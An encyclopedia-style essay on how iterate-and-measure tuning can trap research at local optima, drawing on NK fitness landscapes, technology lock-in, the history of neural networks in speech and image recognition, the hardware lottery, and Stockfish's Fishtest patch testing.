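# Local tuning and redesign in machine learning, software and AI alignment research

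## What tuning can and cannot reach

In iterate-and-measure research, people change a system, score it on a fixed measure, and keep the change if the score improves. Programmers use this method to improve chess engines, web companies use it to adjust their pages, and a large part of machine learning consists of little else. It requires no theory of why a change helps, and small gains add up to large ones over hundreds of rounds.

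Local tuning may miss better redesigns. A redesign changes a system's basic structure or idea, so people usually have to tune many of its parts again, while the established design it must beat has already been tuned. An established design is at a local optimum if no small change improves it but a quite different design would be better. Researchers who keep only what scores higher today may never leave that optimum. Speech researchers made this complaint about their own field in 1995, and the same worry arises in AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers or users intend, including where no one can check them. Empirical alignment research trains, tests or inspects existing models and is judged by its results, while theoretical alignment research uses definitions, proofs and argument, often about systems that do not yet exist.

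### An untuned newcomer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing system cannot score above 80 on some test. It starts at 60, and each round of tuning halves the gap to its ceiling, so it scores 79.4 after five rounds. A redesigned system has a ceiling of 90 and scores 50 before any tuning. If each round halves its gap too, it scores 70 after one round and 80 after two, which is higher than the existing system would score after any number of rounds.

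| Rounds of tuning | Incumbent (ceiling 80) | Redesign (ceiling 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 75 | 80 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 85 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 88.8 |

A team that keeps only immediate gains compares 50 with 79.4 and drops the redesign on the first day, so it never gets the results in the lower rows of the right-hand column. Giving both designs equal tuning is fairer, but the redesign still loses at zero rounds and only ties at one.

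Readers can easily see the team's mistake because the table shows the ceilings, but the team has only the scores. Another new system, with a ceiling of 75, could also start at 50, and no amount of tuning would make it worth having. One round of tuning is enough to tell the two apart, since the bad one reaches 62.5 and the good one 70. But the team has to do that tuning on a system that currently looks much worse than the one in use.

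### Why dependence between parts matters

The example assumes that the incumbent has a low ceiling. The NK model, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised to study evolution, gives a reason such ceilings exist. Kauffman and Levin (1987) wrote in *A General Theory of Adaptive Walks* that biology had essentially no theory of adaptation on a "rugged" landscape, which has many peaks and valleys. Height on the landscape represents how well a design works, and neighbouring points are designs that differ in a single part.

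Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes And Its Application to Maturation*, set the model up as follows. A system has N parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part makes a contribution to the overall score, and the size of that contribution depends on the part's own state and on the states of K other parts. There are therefore 2^(K+1) situations in which a part can find itself, and for each of them the model draws a contribution at random between 0 and 1. The score of the whole design is the average over its parts:

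W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

A search starts from some design, flips one part at a time, and keeps a flip only if W rises. It stops at a design with a higher W than all N of its neighbours.

Their smallest example has three parts, each depending on the other two, and eight possible designs. The best design, 100, scores 0.83. Design 111 scores 0.70, and the three designs that differ from it in one part score 0.63, 0.53 and 0.40, so a search that changes one part at a time and accepts only improvements stops at 111. A search that starts at 011 must move to 111, its only better neighbour. Getting from 111 to 100 requires changing two parts, and changing either one first lowers the score.

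With K = 0, each part has a better state regardless of the others, so a searcher can settle the parts one by one and always reaches the same single peak. *NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1997) explains that once parts depend on each other, a change that improves one part's contribution may lower another's, and a state that was right for a part may stop being right when its partner changes. As these conflicts increase, so does the number of designs in which every single repair does some damage elsewhere. When K reaches its maximum, N − 1, every change redraws every contribution. A design and its N neighbours then have unrelated scores, so the chance that the design is the best of that group is 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of local optima among the 2^N designs is 2^N/(N + 1).

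Kauffman and Weinberger counted the optima in simulations. With 16 parts, which allow 65,536 designs, they found on average 26 local optima at K = 2, 184 at K = 4, 1,109 at K = 8 and 4,370 at K = 15. The formula gives about 3,855 for the last case, and they could not explain the excess. More optima did not always mean worse results, because some dependence between parts creates better combinations, although too much stops the search before it reaches them. With 96 parts, searches ended at an average score of 0.66 when the parts were independent, 0.72 when each depended on four others chosen at random, and 0.58 when each depended on all the others.

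*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applied this model to companies. An organisation's initial form has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the organisation climbs. When conditions changed in the model, organisations whose parts depended heavily on each other failed at high rates, and their survival was associated with successful wholesale reorientation. Loosely coupled organisations could survive through local adjustment. If the same holds for research, the designs most at risk are those whose components people have tuned to fit one another.

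### Proposal, recognition and adoption

A better design can go unused because no one has thought of it (proposal), because the measure doesn't reflect its worth (recognition), or because the field hasn't taken it up (adoption).

When nobody proposes an idea, the failure leaves almost no evidence, because there is no low score or rejected paper. People notice it only when somebody shows that someone could have proposed the idea years earlier. Iterate-and-measure affects the proposal step indirectly, by taking up the time and attention of the people who might have had the idea.

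Recognition fails in the worked example because the team measures too early. It can also fail because the measure does not cover what improved. An accuracy test does not measure whether a new design is easier to inspect or repair, and more tuning will not change that. This kind of failure does leave evidence, since somebody built the redesign and recorded a disappointing number.

When adoption fails, people keep using the existing design even though a public comparison favours the redesign. They may have good reasons. If a redesign scores two points higher but requires a laboratory to rewrite all its software, switching may not be worthwhile for that laboratory, even if the field as a whole would benefit.

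A field that lacks new ideas needs a different remedy from one that has them but cannot switch because they score poorly at first. Tolerating low early scores helps only the second kind of field, which would gain nothing from more ideas.

### How an early lead lasts

Adoption can go wrong even when everyone involved is well informed and sensible. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people use them. This can happen because the technology improves with experience or because its users need compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an entry in the economic history encyclopedia EH.net, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to each railway when more connecting lines share it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy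 to a technology that may not be the efficient one, and that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo the result.

The simplest version of the mechanism, which appears in Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, involves no chance. Suppose technology A gives its first user a benefit of 10 and gains 1 with every user, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first user picks A. The second compares 11 with 8 and also picks A, as does everyone after that, each choosing the better option available to them. The eleventh user gets 20 from A and would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen it, but as things stand B would still give them only 8.

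Chance matters when users have different tastes. In Arthur's model, two kinds of user arrive in random order, half preferring A and half preferring B. While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, each user follows their own taste and the lead follows a random walk. Those who prefer B switch to A once A's lead in users exceeds (b − a)/s, where b − a is how much more they like B to begin with and s is how much each earlier user adds to a technology's value for them. From then on everybody chooses A. With probability one, one technology or the other eventually gains a large enough lead to take the whole market, but nobody can predict which from the tastes and returns alone.

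Arthur's historical examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to keep typebars from jamming, and the petrol car's victory over steam. These examples are weaker than his theorem. For steam, Arthur relies on later engineering estimates of what it might have become with equal development. Economists have also objected to such stories, arguing that anyone who could demonstrate a large loss would also have a chance to profit from ending it. Arthur's model excludes that possibility because nobody in it owns a technology or can pay for its early losses. The model also requires returns to keep rising, and Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of experience run out.

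Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, model competing firms that set prices. Their result resembles the example of the untuned redesign. A firm that adopts a new technology pays for the disruption and starts at a disadvantage, which may persist if a rival captures the customers the firm needs to learn. Firms can then pass over a technology that would leave everyone at least as well off, or prefer one that pays sooner but has lower total value. In their model, more competition for the adopting firm led to more adoption.

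Research also has increasing returns. Each group that works on the incumbent approach produces code, settings and trained students that make the incumbent a better choice for the next group. Lock-in is the part of the incumbent's advantage that comes from this accumulated work and that a rival would also have had with the same history.

### How far the argument goes

This argument applies to combining small steps with a demand for immediate gains, not to measurement itself. A team can replace half its system and score the result, and in the three-part example, changing two parts at once raises the score from 0.70 to 0.83. However, a system of 16 two-state parts allows 16 single changes, 120 pairs and 560 triples, so a team that wants to make large changes needs some idea of which ones to try. It can also decide in advance to tolerate a few rounds of losses, as several standard search methods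 do.

A rugged landscape may also be easier to climb than you would expect from the number of its peaks. The best evidence comes from biology. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) used genome editing to measure how well more than 260,000 variants of one enzyme work in the presence of an antibiotic that attacks it. They found 514 peaks and many uphill routes to the highest ones. About three-quarters of uphill walks from random starting points ended on one of the 74 high peaks, though these were only 14% of the total. They note that chance still heavily influenced which peak a walk reached.

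Part of the explanation may be that the parts of real systems do not combine at random. In *Accessibility of Modified NK Fitness Landscapes*, Nunns and Riehl (2025) changed the NK model so that each group of interacting parts has one best arrangement and tends to do worse the further it is from that arrangement. Across 3,000 simulated landscapes for each setting, this raised the share of starting points with an uphill route to the best design, even where many local optima remained. However, a search will not necessarily take an uphill route that exists. Other biological maps are also less encouraging. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (2024), uphill routes led to some high peaks from about half of the 15,673 variants, and to others from only one. We cannot tell from these studies whether a speech recogniser or a language model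 is more like the enzyme or the random landscape.

Most radical ideas fail, and people find out which ones by measuring them. The NK model gives a reason to expect this failure rate. In the model's fully random case, the share of neighbouring designs that improve on the current one halves, on average, with each successful step, so the better the current design is, the less likely any given alternative is to beat it. A rule that rejects low scorers will reject many bad redesigns for each good one it rejects.

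Whether the rule is worth keeping depends on how much tuning can still improve the incumbent. In the invented example, suppose one newcomer in ten has the ceiling of 90 and the other nine have ceilings of 75. Tuning each of the ten for one round identifies the good one, and an eleventh round brings it to 80. This search is a poor use of effort early on, when a single round adds 10 points to the incumbent. Once the incumbent is at 79.4, more tuning can add at most 0.6 points, and the search looks worthwhile.

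### Is science as a whole stuck?

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) makes the most sweeping version of the case, arguing that all scientific knowledge sits in a local optimum. Mabrok assigns every possible scientific framework an "explanatory cost" made up of what it fails to predict, how hard it is to compute with, and how much it obscures the structure of nature. The thesis is that small changes to present frameworks can't lower this cost much, but some very different framework has a lower one. In this account, scientists stay with present frameworks because of habits of thought, inherited mathematics and academic institutions, and because war and politics determine whose methods spread.

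Mabrok never computes the cost for any framework, so neither half of the claim is tested, that science is at a local optimum or that a better framework exists. The second half is hard to doubt, since some conceivable framework is surely better, but it doesn't tell scientists whether they could find one with a tolerable amount of effort. The first half is hard to reconcile with Mabrok's own description of ordinary incremental science as enormously productive. If small steps still bring large gains, science is not at an optimum, even a local one. To the objection that science has revolutions, Mabrok replies that they are too rare and change too little, since quantum mechanics gave up determinism but kept differential equations. Mabrok gives no standard for how many revolutions there should be, which this reply needs.

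Mabrok's individual cases are more useful than the thesis. In 2022, Haithem Taha and colleagues derived a theory of aerodynamic lift from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics, and it covers wing shapes for which the textbook theory fails. Mabrok says the pioneers of flight could have used the same principle but never did. If so, this was a failure of proposal that lasted about a century. Significance testing, Mabrok's "clearest example" of institutional lock-in, is a weaker case. It has kept its place in journals and textbooks even though, Mabrok argues, Bayesian methods are better. But Mabrok also says that Bayesian methods were computationally intractable until modern algorithms arrived, and ease of computation is part of explanatory cost. Significance testing may therefore have been the better method for much of the twentieth century, and only its survival since those algorithms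 arrived could count as lock-in.

Mabrok extends the argument to AI. AI could search old literature for abandoned ideas, but it could also entrench current frameworks by making work within them so productive that nobody has a reason to leave. Mabrok asserts that the overwhelming majority of AI work in science entrenches current frameworks, but gives no count.

An argument at this level can show that a field may be stuck while everyone in it behaves reasonably, and it can help an investigator decide which mechanisms to look for, but it cannot identify a field that is stuck. To do that, an investigator has to name the rival design, find out when it first became available, and compare it with the incumbent after both designs have had a fair amount of tuning, using a measure that people on both sides accept.

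## Neural networks in speech and image recognition

Such a comparison exists for speech recognition. Researchers had a rival design by about 1990 and agreed on how to score it. Some of them complained in print that their colleagues' habits were keeping new ideas out. About twenty years later, a version of that design beat the established one by a wide margin. In 2012, a design that was also more than twenty years old had similar success in image recognition.

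### Speech recognisers in the 1990s

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Frederick Jelinek, who led early statistical work on the problem at IBM and later taught at Johns Hopkins University, described the task as a search. Given the sound A, the recogniser looks for the word sequence W that makes this product largest:

P(A|W) × P(W)

P(W) is the probability that a user would say those words, and P(A|W) is the probability that those words would produce that sound. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound nearly alike, so the choice between them depends mainly on P(W). A language model estimates P(W), which in the 1990s usually meant counting how often each word followed the two before it.

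A hidden Markov model supplied P(A|W), the probability of the audio given the words. The software cut the recording into overlapping windows of 20 to 30 milliseconds and turned each one into a list of numbers describing the strength of the sound at different frequencies. It then looked up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and replaced it with a chain of states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of each speech sound. From one window to the next, the model either stayed in the same state or moved on, with a learned probability for each, so the same chain could fit both slow and fast speech. The states are called "hidden" because the software has to infer them from the sound. Each state had a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves fitted to training recordings, which measured how well the numbers from a window matched that state. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) wrote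 in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that most recognisers still worked this way.

Researchers compared recognisers by word error rate. They line up the output with a correct transcript of N words and count the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "please call me at nine" and the system transcribes it as "please fall me nine", it has replaced one of the five words and left out another, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words also count as errors.

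The hidden Markov design owed its own position to this kind of scoring. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, describes a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed with a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system narrowly, then decisively in a larger contest the next year, and the two results settled a debate that had gone on for years.

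### The case for raising the error rate

By the mid-1990s, researchers had spent years tuning the hidden Markov design. Bourlard (1995) argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* that pursuing whatever lowers the error rate often suppresses innovation. In his account, such tuning brings the leading approaches to a local minimum of error, after which almost any sufficiently new approach makes an existing system worse. He described successful ideas that had first raised the error rate, in one case to 130%. He expected more such ideas in areas such as merging the acoustic and language models, training models to discriminate between alternatives, and decoding speech in ways closer to human hearing.

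Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) expanded the argument into a 27-page article with the same title in *Speech Communication*. Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restated its core as the formula error = F(P), where P stands for the system parameters that affect the error rate. F is the rugged landscape of the NK model upside down, with valleys of low error in place of peaks. A team may have to accept more errors for a while to reach a deeper valley.

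The journal printed replies in the same issue. Jelinek (1996), in *Five speculations (and a divertimento)*, agreed that recognisers should use what people know about hearing and speech production. He added that aeroplanes have wings but do not flap them, which suggests he wanted engineers to borrow from nature selectively. Seneff (1996) and Flanagan (1996) contributed shorter comments.

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud in quiet conditions. At the end of the decade, the best systems still had error rates of 30–40% on telephone conversations. But a large number of remaining errors doesn't show that more tuning of the same design would fail to remove them. The argument can also be used to defend bad ideas. Its proponents had a stake in it too. Hermansky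 and Morgan acknowledged that the 1996 article had largely been about approaches they were proposing themselves.

In their 2003 retrospective, Hermansky and Morgan noted that speech papers almost always test the hypothesis that "the performance of the system improves", and that papers reporting a failure hardly ever appear. As reviewers and editors they had rarely received any, so they suspected that authors were censoring themselves. They wanted colleagues to publish well-designed failures and to keep pushing successful techniques until they failed, so that others could see where the gains stopped.

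They also described how years of accepting small gains had affected the systems. At a workshop in 2003, the speech researcher Jordan Cohen had asked where anyone could find beauty in the field. Hermansky and Morgan took him to mean that recognisers had become collections of modules that often interfered with one another, though each "was a win" when someone added it. In the NK model, this kind of dependence between parts creates local optima.

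### Neural networks inside the old design

The rival design used a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A training method called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error and adjusts the weight to reduce that error.

By about 1990, Bourlard and Morgan had a hybrid recogniser that kept the hidden Markov model but used a network in place of the Gaussian mixtures. The network takes several consecutive windows of sound and gives the probability of each state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which Bayes' rule supplies up to a factor that is the same for all states:

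P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

The rest of the recogniser could therefore stay as it was.

Morgan's group at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley put a lot of work into this idea. According to slides by Dan Ellis (1999), the group built a dedicated computer, the Ring Array Processor, and later boards with a custom chip. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues (1999), in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, described a hybrid system for transcribing broadcast news and investigated how network size interacted with the amount of training data. For two decades the redesign had a working version, published results and capable advocates, but most of the field stayed with the older acoustic methods. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005), including Bourlard and Hermansky, wrote in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that the core acoustic operation had remained essentially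 the same for decades.

From 2009, several groups reported good results from deep networks, which have many layers between input and output. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011), from Microsoft, gives the clearest figures. On a standard test of telephone calls, a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures had a word error rate of 27.4%, and one with a deep network had 18.5%, about a third lower. The older system was a fair baseline, since its developers had trained it to discriminate between alternatives, one of the directions on Bourlard's list. However, both recognisers ran in a single pass and without adapting to the speaker, so the test did not include the most elaborate systems of the time.

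The Microsoft design added context-dependent states and pretraining to the hybrid of about 1990. The states, taken from mainstream recognisers, represent a speech sound differently depending on the sounds before and after it. Pretraining is a preliminary stage that gives a deep network good starting weights. In *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) reported that the design had more than 9,000 states and up to nine hidden layers, and was trained on over 300 hours of speech. They then tested whether the networks also benefited from adjustments that others had developed for the sound data in Gaussian systems.

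A year later, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint overview by four research groups, reported that deep networks had outperformed Gaussian mixtures on a variety of benchmarks, "sometimes by a large margin".

These results support only part of Bourlard's argument. He was right that a quite different approach could do much better, but he had expected such an approach to raise the error rate first. This one lowered it from early on. Before the one-third reduction, the same kind of network had already removed 16% of errors on another task. One reason for this early improvement is that the researchers replaced a single component that was only loosely connected to the rest of the recogniser. The search for the best word sequence needs a score for each state and works the same way whether the score comes from a Gaussian mixture or a network. The network also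 benefited from earlier tuning, because it used the states that mainstream researchers had worked out for their own systems.

### Why it took twenty years

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes most of the delay in accepting deep networks to the computers of the period. Training and running a network consists mainly of multiplying large matrices, which a machine can split into many simple operations and do at the same time. General-purpose processors were poorly suited to this because data had to pass one piece at a time through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and film, do many simple operations at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and that a year later others did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

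Researchers began to run neural networks on GPUs around 2004, seven years before the Microsoft result. If networks of that size were impractical before then, the field's habits could account for at most about a third of the gap between 1990 and 2011, the years when speech researchers had the means but did not use them. Missing data explains less in this case, because the Microsoft team trained on Switchboard telephone conversations from the early 1990s.

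The estimate could be too low if a less conservative field would have built suitable machines earlier. Hooker notes that researchers were calling for massively parallel hardware in the early 1980s, and that the specialised machines that followed did not last because custom chips cost too much and had no consumer market. She mistakenly lists the Ring Array Processor among machines designed for logic programming, but ICSI's speech group built it to train neural networks. Its history still supports her main point, since even a group with its own hardware could not train the networks that won in 2011.

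Researchers also didn't know how to train deep networks. Koch and Peterson describe networks of the period as needing "art-like fiddling" and repeated attempts before they worked. Pretraining helped, and researchers later found that with plenty of labelled data they could skip it and start from random weights, provided they chose the scale of those weights carefully. Someone could have discovered how to choose the scale on a small network many years earlier. The complaint about tuning culture is more plausible here, because a field that gave more attention to networks might have found the method sooner, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

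### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the yearly contest that ran on it from 2010 to 2017 as a striking showcase for deep learning. Contestants trained their systems on about 1.3 million images. The organisers scored the systems on held-out images, usually by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label, out of a thousand, was not among the system's five best guesses.

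In 2012, AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The best entry from any other team had 26.2%.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which passes small grids of weights, called filters, over the whole image. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge. Because the same filter serves every position, the network has to learn a pattern only once, and later layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones. Kunihiko Fukushima had published a network of this general kind by 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Koch and Peterson call AlexNet "nearly identical in architecture" to LeCun's 23-year-old design, but much larger. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, compared with three hidden layers and about 10,000 weights in LeCun's. This slightly understates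 what was new in AlexNet, which also used a simpler function to compute each unit's output, speeding up training, and randomly switched units off during training so that the network would not merely memorise its examples.

Other researchers accepted the result quickly. Koch and Peterson found that the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the new paradigm from that year and notes that the first conference devoted to deep learning was held then too. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), said there had been a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thought acceptance might have taken many more years without a benchmark that the community broadly understood.

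The size of the gap helps explain the speed. *Position* (2026), which criticises the field's reliance on benchmarks, points out that which method scores best often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain. Those objections can undermine a gain of half a point but have very little force against one of 11 points. The network's makers had also tuned it before they entered it in the contest, and Krizhevsky had already developed such networks on smaller image collections.

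ImageNet supplied the examples needed to train a network with 60 million weights, as well as the test of how well it performed. Speech researchers did not need their benchmark to supply training examples. Earlier public image collections were much smaller, and labelling as many photographs as ImageNet contained had previously cost too much. Research on convolutional networks before ImageNet therefore cannot show what the 1989 design would have achieved if researchers had been more patient, because they would still have needed the images and the GPUs.

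Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a held-out test supports conclusions about new examples from the same source, but broader conclusions need further evidence. A high score on one contest therefore does not by itself show progress on image recognition in general. For neural networks, some further evidence came from parallel results on other image collections and in language processing, which Koch and Peterson mention, and from the speech results, which used a different kind of data and a different measure.

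### Did the field narrow afterwards?

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks helped AI research advance, but argue that benchmarks then led it into a "monoculture" of ever larger neural networks. To test this, they searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches. Papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while the rate of publication on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the rapidly growing field shrank.

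These counts show that the field narrowed, but they don't quite show that deep learning displaced the alternatives, because about as many papers on the older methods appeared each year as before. Almost all the new effort went into networks, as we would also expect if newcomers had correctly judged where the best opportunities were.

Koch and Peterson's account of the incentives is more persuasive. When researchers judge a contribution by whether it beats the best existing score, the safest plan is to make small improvements to the current best system. Large companies have the same incentive. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable". Anyone who follows this reasoning will keep changing the current system and measuring the results, and has no reason to spend a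 year on a design that starts out worse.

They also note that machine learning papers of the 1980s and 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data looked good even if another eventually beat it. Tables that report only accuracy largely replaced those plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, argues that the process reinforced itself because deep networks are hard to understand, which made them harder to judge except by benchmarks, where they did best. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, likewise concludes that benchmark practice often puts top scores ahead of wider social concerns.

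The most accurate model may be the wrong design for people who mainly want one that is easy to explain or that needs little data or electricity, and an accuracy table won't show this. But they can still choose another design. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists use older methods where deep networks are impractical or where other qualities matter more.

Koch and Peterson's history also contains good evidence against blaming benchmarks. From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers had generous funding, few external tests and many competing theories. This led to rival camps that could not settle their disagreements, and then to a collapse in funding. The field made its most dramatic progress after it adopted narrow benchmarks. Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge than open-ended exploration.

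### The hardware lottery and capsule networks

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades before winning it. Both chips and programming languages held them back. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suited rule-based systems but made neural networks awkward to write.

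She is concerned that the methods that succeeded on existing hardware now influence which hardware gets built next. A new chip typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for uses that they expect to last. Since deep learning became profitable, they have built chips specifically for matrix multiplication. This lock-in puts researchers at a disadvantage from the start if their designs need other operations.

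Capsule networks are the best-documented example. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the best-known version in 2017 to address weaknesses of convolutional networks, which handle rotated objects badly and represent poorly how an object's parts fit together. A unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers that can describe, for example, a part's position and angle. Capsules send their output mainly to the capsules in the next layer on which their predictions agree.

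In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) reported that the operations in such networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but not on GPUs or Google's own machine learning chips, which almost all researchers in the field used. Software for those chips relies on kernels, routines that specialists have tuned by hand for a few common operations, so a new operation needs a new kernel. Some tools generate kernels automatically, but in one experiment with an ordinary convolution, the generated code was still eight times slower than it should have been after an hour of searching. Another search found a routine faster than a hand-tuned one after about 17 minutes, but a whole program needs many such routines.

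The best solution available to them was to express the capsules using operations the software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required. Hand-tuned kernels also expect data in a fixed layout, so even a good new kernel may have to convert its inputs and outputs. Barham and Isard concluded that systems for numerical computing were stuck in a "local basin", where developers kept making five-year-old benchmarks run faster while gradually making it harder to try new ideas.

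This evidence shows that testing a capsule network took far more resources than testing a convolutional network of similar merit. A team with fixed resources can therefore give the capsule network fewer rounds of tuning. The evidence does not show that capsule networks would have won with equal support. They had a famous advocate and much publicity, and researchers could still test them on small problems, where slow code matters less. Hooker herself says it is hard to determine whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

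Hardware doesn't explain every unused idea either. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses two ways in which biological neurons differ from artificial ones. Biological neurons communicate in brief spikes, which standard chips handle badly. Their branches also transform each input before the cell adds the inputs together, whereas an artificial unit adds them first. Programmers could often copy the second feature by changing a single line of code, yet few have adopted it. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute this to researchers caring about what works rather than about resemblance to the brain. Since the change is so easy to test, it has most likely gone unused because it doesn't help much.

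### Was the winner simply better?

For the contests of 2011 and 2012, the answer is mostly yes. Deep networks won in both speech and images, against different rivals and on different data and measures, so a single badly chosen benchmark cannot explain both wins. The networks also had no advantage in tools at that point. Speech researchers had built their tools around hidden Markov models, and chip makers had developed GPUs for games. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance, because it alone could make full use of large datasets and parallel chips. But the ability to improve with more data and computation is a property of the design, and a very valuable one when both are getting cheaper.

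Comparisons made since 2012 are harder to interpret because each year has added chips, software and trained people that suit neural networks, and a rival method that loses today may be losing partly because it lacks that support. In 2020 Hooker pointed to signs that enlarging networks was reaching its limits. For example, the number of weights almost doubled between two versions of an image network, but accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Larger networks have since achieved far more than that example suggested, so neural networks were not close to their limits, and researchers who kept working on them were not wasting their time.

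Convolutional networks eventually lost their lead in image recognition. When Fishman and Hancox-Li wrote in 2022, the five highest-scoring models on ImageNet were all transformers, a design that came from machine translation. Researchers had taken about ten years to replace the convolutional design that won in 2012, and the replacement was another neural network that ran well on the chips they already had.

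## Chess engines: Stockfish and neural evaluation

Stockfish, a leading chess program, adopted neural networks in August 2020, eight years after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Volunteers have developed Stockfish as free software since 2008, mostly by nearly pure iterate-and-measure, scoring each change by playing the new version against the old. They publish the results, so we can compare the gains from years of small changes with the gain from one redesign.

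### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to, giving higher numbers to positions that are better for White. Suppose White has two moves. After move A, Black can reach a position worth +0.5 or one worth +1. After move B, Black can reach −1 or +3. Black would pick the lower number each time, so A is worth +0.5, B is worth −1, and White should play A. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. Once the engine has found that A is worth +0.5 and that B allows a reply worth −1, it can skip Black's other replies to B.

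Stockfish also skips moves that merely look bad and searches deeper after important moves such as checks. According to the Stockfish FAQ, at a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available each turn.

Until 2020, people wrote the evaluation by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it as a weighted sum:

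v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ measures a feature of the position, such as material, pawn structure or king safety, and each w is a weight that the developers set by manual and automatic tuning. The sum is quick to compute, which let Stockfish search about 70 million positions per second in the tests.

### How Fishtest judges a patch

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula predicts this average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

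expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An engine rated 100 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 64%, while a one-point lead gives 50.14%. A few games are not enough to detect a one-point improvement.

Gary Linscott built Fishtest in 2013 to detect such improvements. Volunteers' computers download the current Stockfish and the patched version, play the two against each other and upload the results. According to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, by June 2026 Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games, which works out to about a minute per game.

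Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, for instance that the patch is worth −0.5 points and that it is worth +1.5. As results arrive, the software computes

LLR = ln [ P(results if +1.5) / P(results if −0.5) ]

A patch passes when its log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. These limits equal ±ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the false-positive and false-negative rates near 5% each. A very good or very bad patch reaches a limit quickly, while a borderline one may need a hundred thousand games. Fishtest also scores games in pairs, which saves substantial computing according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*.

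Most patches must pass two tests, first in games with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, then in games six times as long. Patches that remove code face a looser test, because simpler code is worth having even without a gain in strength. In an example from Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a contributor deleted part of a formula, and the patch passed after 38,008 short games and 91,232 longer ones.

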